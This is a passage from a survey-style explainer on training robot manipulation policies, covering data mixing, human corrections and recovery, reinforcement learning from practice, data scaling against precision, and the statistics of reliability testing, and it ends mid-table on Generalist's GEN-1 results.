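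Image-text data contains no movements, so it should make up a smaller share of the training mix than other robots' demonstrations, which also teach the policy to move. Lin, Arora and colleagues mixed target-robot data with image-text data at a ratio of 9 to 1, and with other robots' demonstrations at 6 to 4 in the first phase. A larger share of image-text data lowered success on familiar tasks, and a smaller share reduced the gains elsewhere.

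When data comes from many sources, the largest can dominate training. Yuan and colleagues therefore weighted each human video collection by the square root of its length. Their largest collection is about 570 times as long as their smallest, but training drew on it only about 24 times as often. This weighting helps preserve the variety in small collections, but it repeats their recordings more often. It also doesn't account for quality, so a short collection with poor hand tracking still receives extra weight.

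### What the target robot still has to supply

The evidence that data from other sources can fill gaps is strongest when the missing information concerns places, objects, wording or the rules of a task. On the egg and dresser tasks, Kareer and colleagues found human video nearly as useful as a similar amount of new data from the target robot. But when the robot had to clear a table of new objects, the policy scored 65 percent with the target robot's data and 25 percent with human data alone. About seven and a half hours of demonstrations from a different robot arm also helped with the table, but less than data from the target robot.

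Closing a gripper is harder to learn from human video. Kareer and colleagues could not reliably estimate how far open a hand was while it held an object, so they took every gripper command from robot data. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that more human video improved predictions of wrist movement but not of finger movement.

Robot data also helps more when it closely matches the robot being used. Wu, Lu and colleagues tested GR00T N1.6 on four robots. It succeeded in 14.3 percent of attempts on the Galaxea R1Pro and in no more than 6.5 percent on any of the others. The researchers attribute this difference to the large amount of Galaxea R1Pro data in the model's pretraining.

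Borrowed data can reduce the number of new demonstrations a robot needs. Lin, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their combined model on 200 demonstrations of each of three long tasks, such as packing a bag and putting away clean dishes, and the model then completed 90.2 percent of the steps on average. A model pretrained only on the target robot's data did worse after the same fine-tuning, often because it failed at precise steps such as fitting a cap onto a bottle. The borrowed data therefore also improved precision, but only when combined with demonstrations of those exact tasks on the target robot.

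Physical differences remain the gap that these data sources are least certain to fill. Lin, Arora and colleagues tested changes in how scenes looked, but not in how heavy or slippery the objects were or how quickly the robot responded. Simulation can vary those properties, but it models contact imperfectly, so a team still has to check the result on its own robot.

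## Can failures and corrections teach a robot to recover?

Because teams mostly train on clean, successful recordings, their data contains few examples of a robot responding to a mistake. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, looked for two kinds of response in a 1 percent sample of DROID, about 760 recordings. A recovery takes the robot back to a familiar earlier situation, for example by lifting the gripper clear of a tilted mug. A correction completes the current step from wherever the robot is, for example by pushing the tilted mug upright in the rack. Only 3.7 percent of the recordings contained a recovery, and 16.6 percent contained a correction.

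Hu and colleagues doubt that having operators stage failures and then recover from them works well, because a staged mistake may look nothing like the mistakes a particular policy makes. Most methods therefore start with rollouts of the policy itself.

### A person takes over

The simplest method is human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a practical version of DAgger. A person watches the policy run and takes control only when a failure looks likely. The method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee because the person labels only some of the states the policy reaches.

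HG-DAgger requires a robot to run a flawed policy repeatedly with a person ready to step in. *RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen et al., 2026) replaces the robot with a phone mounted on a hand-held gripper. The phone sends its camera image to a server that runs the policy, then draws the predicted path over the live picture. The user moves the gripper along this path, but if it leads to the wrong block, the user demonstrates the right movement instead. The server keeps retraining the policy on an equal mix of corrections and original demonstrations, so the user sees the effect within minutes.

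Fang and colleagues compared correcting a policy by phone with correcting it on a running robot, using a task that involved sorting three coloured blocks into boxes. Each policy started with 100 demonstrations and received 50 corrections. In 20 attempts on a real robot, the phone-corrected policy scored 0.91 out of 1 and the robot-corrected policy scored 0.88, a gap too small to favour either method. However, a correction took 55.7 seconds with the phone and 91.5 seconds with the robot. The phone shows only the gripper's path, so the person correcting can't see that a grip will slip or a part will jam.

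In another experiment, four people, each in a different room, recorded 12 corrections apiece for the same policy. The score rose from 0.42 to 0.82 in one room and from 0.52 to 0.81 in another. When all 48 corrections came from a single room, the policy did slightly better in that room (0.86 compared with 0.81) but worse in the other three (0.87 compared with 0.93). Variety seems to help with corrections as it does with demonstrations, although the experiment did not test the policy in unfamiliar rooms.

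Corrections can also make a policy worse. In a towel-folding task, an expert watched videos of the robot's failures and then recorded corrections with the hand-held gripper. The policy's score fell from 0.73 to 0.50. When corrections were recorded with live feedback from the phone, the score rose to 0.88. Fang and colleagues suggest that seeing the policy's intended movement helps people avoid recording misleading examples.

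### Recording the way back

In HG-DAgger, people tend to push the task forward from whatever awkward position the robot is in. Hu and colleagues found that data collected this way in simulation contained many corrections and few recoveries. In their method, RaC, an operator who takes over must first move the robot back to a familiar position and then complete the current step. A heat map on the operator's screen shows where the gripper spent its time in the original demonstrations. The attempt ends after that step, because the rest of the task would start from a situation the operator had partly created. In simulation, ending the attempt there produced better policies than letting the robot continue, for the same amount of data.

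Moving back undoes progress, but it gives the robot another try. Suppose a policy completes each step of a five-step task with probability 0.6. It completes the whole task with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If it can back out of every failure and try each step up to three times, it completes a step with probability

1 − (1 − 0.6)³ = 0.936

and the whole task with probability 0.936⁵, or about 72 percent.

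The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that every recovery works, so it doesn't apply to failures the robot can't undo, such as a broken mug. Hu and colleagues expect recoveries to be easier to learn than the steps themselves, because there are many acceptable positions to return to. For example, a robot can hold a hanger almost anywhere above a shirt before it tries again, but it must guide the hanger into the collar precisely.

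Hu and colleagues tested RaC on hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight container and packing a burger into a takeaway box, with 60 real-world attempts per task. A policy trained on 5 hours of human data hung the shirt in 78.3 percent of attempts. ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system, reached 75 percent on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours. The two projects used different robots and models, so this comparison is rough. In a more reliable comparison on Hu and colleagues' own robot, RaC needed at most half as much human data as ordinary demonstrations to hang the shirt equally well. RaC also consistently did better than HG-DAgger. The training data included the robot's own complete successes, which were not counted as human data.

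In simulation, the policy's successful rollouts took longer than those of the other methods because the robot spent time backing out and trying again. Even when it succeeds, the robot may be too slow to be useful on a production line.

### Retraining on the robot's own successes

A team can also retrain the policy without corrections by adding the robot's own successful attempts to the demonstrations, a method called filtered behaviour cloning.

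The method adds the most data for situations that the policy already handles well. Suppose a robot makes 500 attempts with an upright mug and 500 with a mug on its side, succeeding in 90 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second. The team gains 450 recordings of upright mugs but only 10 of mugs on their side, because the 490 failures with those mugs contribute nothing. If the original dataset had 100 demonstrations of each, the share with a mug on its side falls from a half to a sixth.

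### Learning from failures as well

Reinforcement learning can use the failures too. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe Recap, a method that Physical Intelligence used to improve a VLA from the π series. For each task, it works as follows:

1. The team fine-tunes the model on demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
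3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain before the task is complete. Training treats a failed attempt as if it still had a very large number of steps to go.
4. The software uses these predictions to label each action "positive" or "negative".
5. The policy trains on all the data, with the label as an extra text input. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the positive label.

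The label depends on a quantity called the advantage. Over N steps, it is

A = (predicted steps remaining before) − (predicted steps remaining after) − N.

Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps and the robot then acts for 50. If the new prediction is 320, the advantage is 400 − 320 − 50 = 30, so the robot made faster progress than expected. If the robot instead knocks something over and the new prediction is 480, the advantage is −130. An action gets the positive label if its advantage is above a threshold that the team sets for each task. Human corrections always get this label.

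Amin and colleagues tested Recap on making espresso, assembling cardboard boxes and folding laundry, and compared the resulting policies with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. On espresso and a varied set of laundry, Recap more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry, where the team measured performance on button-up shirts. On T-shirts and shorts, the demonstration-only policy already succeeded nearly every time, but two rounds of practice still raised completions per hour by 50 percent.

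The team collected 300 practice attempts per round for T-shirts and shorts. For boxes, each of the two rounds had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections, or 1,920 in total. These would have taken 320 hours of robot time if each had lasted the full ten minutes allowed in the tests. Completions per hour on the box task fell after the first round and then doubled in the second.

Practice can also remove a particular mistake. In one test, a T-shirt started in a position that often led the comparison policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts each, without any human corrections, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97 percent of the time. The test used a single shirt in a fixed position, so it shows that practice can fix a known fault but not that it prevents similar faults with other clothes.

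Amin and colleagues advise against relying on corrections alone because taking over disrupts the task, even experts do it inconsistently, and corrections do little to make a robot faster. In a direct test reported in a later version of the paper, *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), removing the robot's unaided attempts from the training data made the policy for T-shirts and shorts worse. The later version also states that the team tested the robots in the same setting where they had practised. The company's results are therefore evidence of better reliability under known conditions, not of robustness to new ones.

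### Practising in a simulated copy

*Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) moves the practice into simulation. The method begins with 50 real demonstrations of a task and 1,000 simulated ones. The policy then practises in 128 simulated copies of the robot's workspace at once, where dropping an object does no harm.

The software divides each task into stages and uses the simulator's exact measurements to find where an attempt failed. Suppose grasping, carrying and placing a block each count for a third of the task, and the robot fails halfway through placing. The attempt scores 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83. Actions in the first two stages receive this score, and actions in the failed stage receive 0. Training rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, so it reinforces the grasping and carrying actions, which now score 0.67, and discourages the placing actions, which score −1. Scoring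 the attempt only as a success or failure would have penalised the good grasp along with the bad placement.

The researchers tested the policies on a real arm with three tasks: placing a block on a coaster, sweeping a cube into a dustpan and inserting a plug. The unfamiliar conditions combined a new tablecloth and background, dimmer light from one side and random object positions. The table gives the results for π0.5, and each figure is based on 90 attempts.

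| Training | Familiar conditions (%) | Unfamiliar conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations | 67.8 | 52.2 |
| 100 real demonstrations | 78.9 | 54.4 |
| 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations | 56.7 | 41.1 |
| The same, then practice scored only by success or failure | 81.1 | 67.8 |
| The same, then practice scored by stage | 84.4 | 72.2 |

Practice with stage scores raised success by 27.7 points in familiar conditions and 31.1 in unfamiliar ones. Part of that gain offset the drop in performance caused by the simulated demonstrations. Compared with 50 real demonstrations alone, the gains were 16.6 and 20 points. Doubling the real demonstrations helped in familiar conditions but hardly at all in unfamiliar ones.

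The evidence for scoring by stage is weaker. The methods in the last two rows differ by only three successes in 90 under familiar conditions and four under unfamiliar ones, and they also used different training algorithms. In simulation, where the algorithm was the same, stage scores did lead to faster learning and higher final success.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the scores identified the stage where an attempt failed. They restarted the simulator from different points in 192 failed attempts to find where the policy could no longer succeed. In 78.1 percent of cases, that point was in the stage the scores had marked as the failure.

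### Average success and the loss of hard starts

Practice depends on the policy succeeding at least occasionally, and its average success rate doesn't show how widely it can do so. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, therefore use a second measure, pass@k. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds, averaged over starting positions. If q is the chance of success in one attempt from a given position, the chance for that position is

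1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose a policy has a 0.5 chance of success from each of two starting positions. Its average success rate, or pass@1, is 0.5, and its pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.5⁸, or about 0.996. Another policy has a chance of 1.0 from the first position and 0.1 from the second. Its pass@1 is higher, at 0.55, but its average pass@8 is only about 0.78, because eight attempts from the second position all fail 43 percent of the time. The second policy is better for a robot that gets a single attempt, although the first is more likely to produce examples of success from both positions.

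Sun and colleagues call pass@1 "reliability" and pass@k for large k "coverage". Coverage in this sense is the range of starting positions from which the policy sometimes succeeds. It is a property of the policy rather than the data, so a policy can lose coverage even if its training data stays the same.

That happened when they trained policies for longer. They trained diffusion policies on five simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations each, and π0.5 on 65 simulated household tasks with 100 each. In both settings, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) peaked earlier in training for large k than average success did. On one of the five tasks, threading, they ran 32 attempts from each of 500 starting positions at every stage of training. Late in training, more positions had many successes, but more also had none. The average could therefore rise even as the policy stopped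 succeeding from some of the hard starting positions.

This probably happens because the policy begins to fit individual demonstrations too closely. Sun and colleagues trained two policies on separate sets of 200 threading demonstrations and compared their actions in situations from neither set. During training, the actions first became more alike and then drifted apart, which suggests that each policy had begun to fit details of its own set. Errors on held-out data also rose most in situations with few similar training examples. Poor data coverage and long training therefore seem to make each other's effects worse.

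The researchers then tested how this affects retraining on a robot's own successes. They took two saved versions of each policy, one from earlier in training and one from the end. The two had similar average success, but the earlier one had higher pass@k. They ran each version for the same number of attempts, then trained a new policy on its successes and the original demonstrations.

| Task | Measure | Retrained with the earlier version's successes | Retrained with the final version's successes |
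|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | Average success | 0.371 | 0.321 |
| Threading | pass@32 | 0.886 | 0.812 |
| Tidying a mug | Average success | 0.558 | 0.502 |
| Tidying a mug | pass@32 | 0.914 | 0.866 |

The two versions had similar average success, so they produced similar numbers of successful recordings. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the earlier version succeeded from more starting positions, which gave the new training data better coverage.

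The earlier versions also gave better results after reinforcement learning. When both versions of π0.5 trained on the same demonstrations, the earlier one still learned new tasks better, so the advantage did not depend on self-generated data. One of the other tests was less convincing. A separate network learned from the rollouts to predict which of two actions was better, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. On threading, it was right 53.4 percent of the time with the earlier version's data and 52.1 percent with the final version's.

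Measuring pass@k on a real robot would take far too many attempts, so Sun and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only held-out demonstrations. For each recorded situation, the policy generates many possible actions, and the method measures how far each is from the demonstrator's. The smallest errors indicate whether the policy can still produce a good action, and the largest indicate how often it acts badly. The smallest errors reach their minimum early in training, while the largest keep shrinking. The method chooses the version of the policy that does best on the weaker of the two measures. On threading, this was the same version that would be chosen based on a full set of rollouts.

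A test on a real robot arm used a policy trained on 680 demonstrations to push a T-shaped block into place. The method chose the version saved after 46 passes through the data over the final version, saved after 200. With five attempts from each of 20 starting positions, the earlier version was 10 percent better on average success and 20 percent better on pass@5. This supports stopping earlier, but the evidence comes from one task and only 20 starting positions.

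Stopping earlier is not always better. On some simulated tasks, a much earlier version with lower average success overtook the others, but only after extensive reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues therefore do not treat pass@k as a universal predictor. To avoid the trade-off, they also tried adding artificial observation-action pairs to the training data. In most of their simulated tasks, this prevented the late loss of pass@k without lowering average success.

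Pass@k assumes that somebody resets the scene after each failure, so a high score does not mean that a robot can try eight times in deployment. A policy that has learned to recover, as in RaC, can sometimes reset the scene itself. Even a small chance of success from a hard start is then worth keeping, because the robot can try again.

### The cost of practice

Counting only the corrections leaves out much of the human work. Suppose a person steps in only when a policy is about to fail. Collecting 50 corrections takes about 500 attempts if the policy fails once in ten attempts, and about 5,000 if it fails once in a hundred. Recap also needs people to judge results and reset the objects between attempts. Chen and colleagues avoid most of that work, but they need a simulated model of every object and have to define the stages of each task by hand.

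Practising on a real robot also means letting it fail near people and breakable things. Simulation removes that danger but may model contact incorrectly. Some teams instead have the robot's policy practise in a learned world model. *Physical AI* warns that a policy can exploit errors in such a model and appear better than it is, so the team still needs physical tests. Besides success rate, the monograph recommends reporting how often a robot recovers from failures, how often people intervene and how many safety incidents occur. Recap was measured by success rate and completions per hour, which don't count the objects a robot breaks while learning.

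A robot learns little from practice if it never succeeds. Recap relies on random variation in the policy's actions and on human corrections to find better ways of doing a task. When Chen and colleagues skipped the initial training on demonstrations, the policy almost never succeeded, even after reinforcement learning. A policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts with a mug lying on its side will need about a thousand attempts to record its first success, whereas a person could demonstrate the movement in one.

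## How much data does each further step in reliability cost?

A robot that loads mugs correctly in 99 percent of attempts and runs 1,000 cycles a day fails about ten times a day, which may be too often if a person has to clear up after every failure. At 99.9 percent it fails about once a day, and at 99.99 percent about once every ten days. Each improvement removes nine tenths of the remaining failures but raises the success rate by less than one percentage point.

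Long tasks need even more reliable steps. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds independently 99 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). *Physical AI* gives the example of a 50-step task with 98 percent reliability per step, which succeeds only about 36 percent of the time. For the 20-step task to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

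Retries help, as they did with RaC, but only when the robot notices that a step has failed. Suppose it detects 90 percent of its failures, and a second try fixes 80 percent of those it detects. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9972,

and the 20-step task succeeds about 95 percent of the time. This calculation leaves out the time that recovery takes. It also assumes independent steps, but a poor grasp early in a task can spoil several later ones, and an average can hide starting positions from which the policy almost always fails.

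### What it takes to halve the failures

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how the failure rate falls as the number of demonstrations grows. They used three simulated tasks: inserting a square peg into a square hole, stacking two slender blocks, and rolling a ball through a distant target. They varied how much error each task allowed, for example by reducing the clearance between peg and hole from 10 millimetres to 4. They trained more than 100 diffusion policies, each on one task, with dataset sizes such as 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 demonstrations.

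For a fixed tolerance, the results roughly followed a power law,

log(1 − SR) = a × log(N) + b,

where SR is the success rate, N is the number of demonstrations, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Lin, Hu and colleagues found the same kind of law for the number of training environments. The slope a is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the less each extra demonstration helps. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/|a|) times as many demonstrations, so a slope of −0.5 would mean four times the data. The table applies this formula to the slopes for the peg task.

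| Clearance (mm) | Slope a | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to cut failures to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.72 | 2.6 times | 24 times |
| 7 | −0.58 | 3.3 times | 53 times |
| 6 | −0.49 | 4.1 times | 110 times |
| 5 | −0.35 | 7 times | 720 times |
| 4 | −0.19 | 38 times | about 180,000 times |

The last column applies both to going from 90 to 99 percent and to going from 99 to 99.9 percent. If a policy reached 99 percent with 10,000 demonstrations, reaching 99.9 percent would take about 240,000 at a clearance of 10 millimetres and 7.2 million at 5 millimetres. Block stacking improved more slowly with added data. Even with the widest blocks, the slope was only −0.26, so halving the failures would take about 14 times as much data.

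These ratios extend the fitted lines far beyond the experiments. At a clearance of 10 millimetres, the line gives a failure rate of about 14 percent with 2,000 demonstrations, so it is weak evidence about failure rates near 1 percent. The 14 percent figure assumes base-2 logarithms, because the paper doesn't specify the base and 2 is the only common one that gives failure rates between 0 and 100 percent at all five clearances. As with the law for training environments, the curve could level off before the failures disappear.

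The slopes are also uncertain. Each point comes from a single training run, because one run took about 20 hours on a large graphics processor. Xu and colleagues also averaged the three best success rates that each policy reached during training, which tends to overstate performance. Small errors in the slope matter most when it is shallow. At 4 millimetres, if the slope were −0.17 instead of −0.19, halving the failures would take 59 times as much data rather than 38 times.

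### The cost of a tighter fit

A second law describes how the amount of data grows as the tolerance shrinks. For a fixed target success rate, it is

log(N) = m / (P − c) + n,

where P is the tolerance, m and n are fitted constants, and c is the limit of the whole system's precision. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without bound, and so does the number of demonstrations.

For the peg task with a target of 90 percent, m is 28.62, n is 7.42 and c is 2.35 millimetres. At a clearance of 10 millimetres, the right-hand side is 28.62/7.65 + 7.42, or about 11.2, which is about 2,300 demonstrations if the logarithm is again taken as base 2. The same calculation gives about 12,000 demonstrations at 7 millimetres, 300,000 at 5 and 28 million at 4. Tightening the fit from 10 to 7 millimetres takes about five times as many demonstrations, and going from 5 to 4 takes more than 90 times as many.

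Taken literally, the law means that no amount of data would enable a robot to insert a peg into a hole with a clearance below 2.35 millimetres. Xu and colleagues did not test clearances that small. They used the first law to estimate, often by extrapolation, how many demonstrations each target would need, and then chose the value of c that best fitted those estimates. One value of c fitted the estimates for three success rates well, which supports the law. But with only five clearances, another steeply rising curve might fit about as well. The limit is more useful for comparing systems than as a hard boundary.

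### Lowering the limit without more data

Xu and colleagues changed the peg system in three ways and estimated c again each time.

| System | Limit c (mm) |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.35 |
| Without the wrist camera | 3.85 |
| Clearer demonstrations | 1.27 |
| Less varied scenes | 1.00 |

The wrist camera gives the policy a close view of the peg and hole. Without it, a clearance of 4 millimetres is barely above the limit, so the law predicts that extra demonstrations would barely help. A team in that position would do better to add a camera than to record demonstrations for another month.

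The less reliable of two demonstration programs produced better training data because its actions were easier to predict from the images. The original program made two small corrections at the entrance to the hole before pushing the peg in. It succeeded about 98 percent of the time at 5 millimetres, but its recordings paired similar images with different movements. A second program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time. Xu and colleagues kept only its successes, and policies trained on those had a much lower limit. This result fits Belkhale and colleagues' account of data quality.

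If m and n stayed the same, lowering c from 2.35 to 1.27 would reduce the number of demonstrations needed for 90 percent success at 4 millimetres from about 28 million to about 250,000. This is only an illustration, since the paper does not give m and n for the altered systems.

The third change narrowed the task by varying only the objects' positions, whereas the original scenes also varied their orientation and size and the location of the hole. A factory can often do the same with a fixture that holds every part at the same angle. The policy then needs less data, but the improvement applies only while the fixture is in place. A household robot can't rely on this kind of control, because dishwashers don't all face the same way.

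More data also helps little if the network is too small to use it. On the ball task, success improved consistently with more demonstrations only after Xu and colleagues enlarged the network.

All of these results come from policies in simulation that each learned one task from scratch by imitation. They don't show how much data each further step in reliability would take for a pretrained VLA on a real robot, or for a policy that also learns from corrections and practice. They do show why a team should check whether its cameras, demonstrations or fixtures are limiting the policy before paying for ten times as many recordings.

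### How many trials a claim needs

The number of trials needed to demonstrate reliability also rises with the success rate. A test only estimates the true rate, so a careful report adds a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. In an example from NVIDIA, a policy succeeds in 90 percent of 70 trials. The interval runs from 80.5 to 95.9 percent, so the policy might fail anywhere from about once in five trials to once in 24. With 1,030 trials, the interval narrows to between 88.0 and 91.8 percent.

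Most robot tests are much smaller than that. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found that the most common number of real trials per condition was ten. Nineteen of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments did not report the number of trials. With ten trials and a success rate near 90 percent, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a paper on a simulated benchmark. With 100 trials, it is about 6 points.

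A perfect score also leaves room for failures. If a policy's true failure rate is f, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of f that makes this chance 5 percent:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Even after 20 successes in 20 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 14 percent. Showing 99 percent reliability takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing 99.9 percent takes about 3,000. At one minute per trial, 3,000 trials take 50 hours of robot time, not counting the time to reset objects.

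A policy that only just meets the claim, failing once in 1,000 trials on average, has a 5 percent chance of passing this test by completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A policy that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance. If the test plan allows one failure, supporting a claim of 99.9 percent reliability takes about 4,700 trials.

### When trials are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. Trials on the same afternoon share the same light, camera calibration and operator, so they tend to succeed or fail together. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) corrects for this with the formula

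effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trials in each session and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same session. If a team runs 300 trials in 15 sessions of 20, and ρ is 0.1, they count as only about 103 independent trials. A perfect score would then support a failure rate below about 2.9 percent instead of 1 percent. With the same correlation and session length, a claim of 99.9 percent would take about 8,700 trials without a failure.

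Long continuous runs have a similar problem, because each job starts from the state the previous one left. A mug that ends up slightly crooked can get in the way of the next ten. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks, therefore recommends treating each run as one observation, or at least accounting for the dependence between jobs. A robot that completes 3,000 cycles in one run has shown that it can run for a long time, but only under one set of conditions.

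Simulation can supply thousands of trials cheaply, but a policy's success rate in simulation may not match its rate on the real robot. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and in 47 of 50 real ones. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* concludes that physical tests alone may not be enough to establish very low failure rates and that developers should add other evidence, such as an engineering analysis of how the system can fail.

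### Telling two policies apart

A team that has collected more data also wants to know whether the new policy is better than the old one. For policies with success rates p₁ and p₂, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives a formula for the number of trials per policy. With the usual settings, it comes to

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 354 trials per policy, assuming an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of reporting one when none exists.

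The formula also shows that testing takes more trials as failures become rarer. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 40 to 20 percent takes about 80 trials per policy, while detecting a drop from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 4,700, although both halve the failure rate. A team whose policy succeeds about 99 percent of the time could therefore double its dataset, improve the policy and still not detect the improvement in an ordinary test.

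Better test designs reduce the number of trials needed. If both policies start from the same scenes, testers can compare them using the scenes where one succeeds and the other fails. Abuelsamen estimates that 57 matched pairs of trials are enough to detect a difference of 20 points, assuming that the two policies get different results in 30 percent of the pairs. Testers can also check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough, using a statistical test designed for repeated checking. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes such a method that also works with partial scores. Abuelsamen cites a comparison that needed 80 trials when each counted only as a success or failure, but 18 when the scores reflected partial progress. Partial scores probably help less near 99.9 percent, where almost every attempt gets the full score.

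### Running a fair test

Even a large test can mislead if the conditions favour one policy. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) sets out practices that later studies have built on. A team should define success before testing, have someone who did not write the criteria score the attempts, and recreate the same starting scenes for every policy. It should also alternate between policies in one session without telling the tester which is running, and report counts as well as percentages. In the paper's example, one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). Abuelsamen notes that with 20 trials per policy, a gap of about this size leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy is actually better.

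Toyota Research Institute followed most of these practices in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations with policies trained on a single task. To set up each starting scene, the tester matched the objects to a reference picture laid over the live camera image. The tester then ran every policy from that scene in random order, without knowing which was which, and reset the objects after each attempt. Each policy had 50 real-robot attempts per task and condition, and the study included about 1,800 such attempts in all.

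After fine-tuning, the pretrained policies did better overall than the single-task ones, and they needed only a third to a fifth as much task-specific data to perform equally well. In the task of setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them. However, the researchers deliberately made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates of around 50 percent, where differences are easiest to see, although some rates turned out much higher or lower. The reduction in data may not be the same between success rates of 99 and 99.9 percent.

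To check the scoring, a second group reviewed about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 rollouts and disagreed with the original success verdict in 2.3 percent of those. That disagreement rate hardly matters when a policy fails half the time, but it is more than twice the failure rate of a policy that is 99 percent reliable. A team claiming 99 percent reliability needs a more dependable way to score attempts, such as a sensor that detects each mug in the rack.

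A report should also count how often people intervene. *Habilis-β* (2026) defines an intervention as any time during a continuous run that the robot exceeds the time limit for a task cycle or an operator has to stop it. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four policies on moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. Operators made safety stops in 2.0 percent of runs with ACT, 4.2 percent with π0.5 and with GR00T N1.6, and 18.6 percent with SmolVLA. The operators did not know which policy was running, and the software randomized the order.

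Arkhangelskiy did not recreate the same starting scenes for each policy, however, and the layout affected the results. GR00T's completion rate changed by 22 points depending on whether the camera and the bin were on the same side, which was more than the difference between GR00T and π0.5. The stop rates also leave out objects that fell outside the work area, so they understate how often a person would have to help. ACT had the fewest stops but took longer per object on average than π0.5 or GR00T, so a factory would need to know both figures before choosing a policy.

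## What do robots at work show?

A film of a robot loading one mug shows that the training data was enough for one attempt in one scene. An endurance run, in which the robot repeats a task for hours in the developer's own building, shows how reliable the policy is under conditions that the developer arranged and probably covered in the training data. A trial at a customer's site can expose gaps in coverage, such as a rack that no demonstration included, if somebody counts every time a person has to help. Paid operation can last long enough to reveal rare failures. But customers buy robots for jobs and places that suit the robots, so a good record there doesn't show that the data covers harder ones.

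Robots deliver food in several cities, move goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026). Companies have not yet deployed robots commercially for most industrial and household tasks. Much of the public evidence on robots that handle objects therefore comes from developers' own tests.

### Generalist's three models

Generalist, a startup whose founders came from Google DeepMind, has published results for three generations of its model. The first, in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025), learned from 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of this data, fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next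 action in held-out recordings. The error followed a power law,

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where L is the prediction error on a task after fine-tuning, D is the number of recorded movements in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted for that task. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would lower the error by about 7 percent, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. The model also had to be large enough. Versions with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 7 billion continued to improve.

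Prediction error is a poor guide to success, so tests on real robots matter more. In tests where the testers did not know which policy was running, policies pretrained on more data succeeded more often after fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of task data. The highest success rates, up to 99 percent in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data. Different people collected the pretraining and task data in different environments, so the benefit of pretraining did not come from seeing the same rooms beforehand.

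Generalist also compared eight pretraining datasets from three suppliers and concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. The published evidence for this is weak, because the best and worst datasets differed by less than 5 percent in prediction error in each group of test tasks, and the company gave no success rates. One result does suggest that the best dataset depends on the next stage of training. Combining two of a supplier's datasets gave a higher prediction error than using either alone, but a better score on a measure that accounts for the spread of actions the policy generates. The company suggests that such a policy may be a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues found something similar when they retrained policies that could still succeed from many starting positions.

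Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, reports much higher reliability. Its pretraining data had grown to over 500,000 hours. As with GEN-0, people wearing low-cost devices recorded the data, and none of it came from robots. Generalist then fine-tuned the model on about one hour of robot data per task. The table shows success rates on three tasks.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining (%) | GEN-0 (%) | GEN-1 (%) |
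|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
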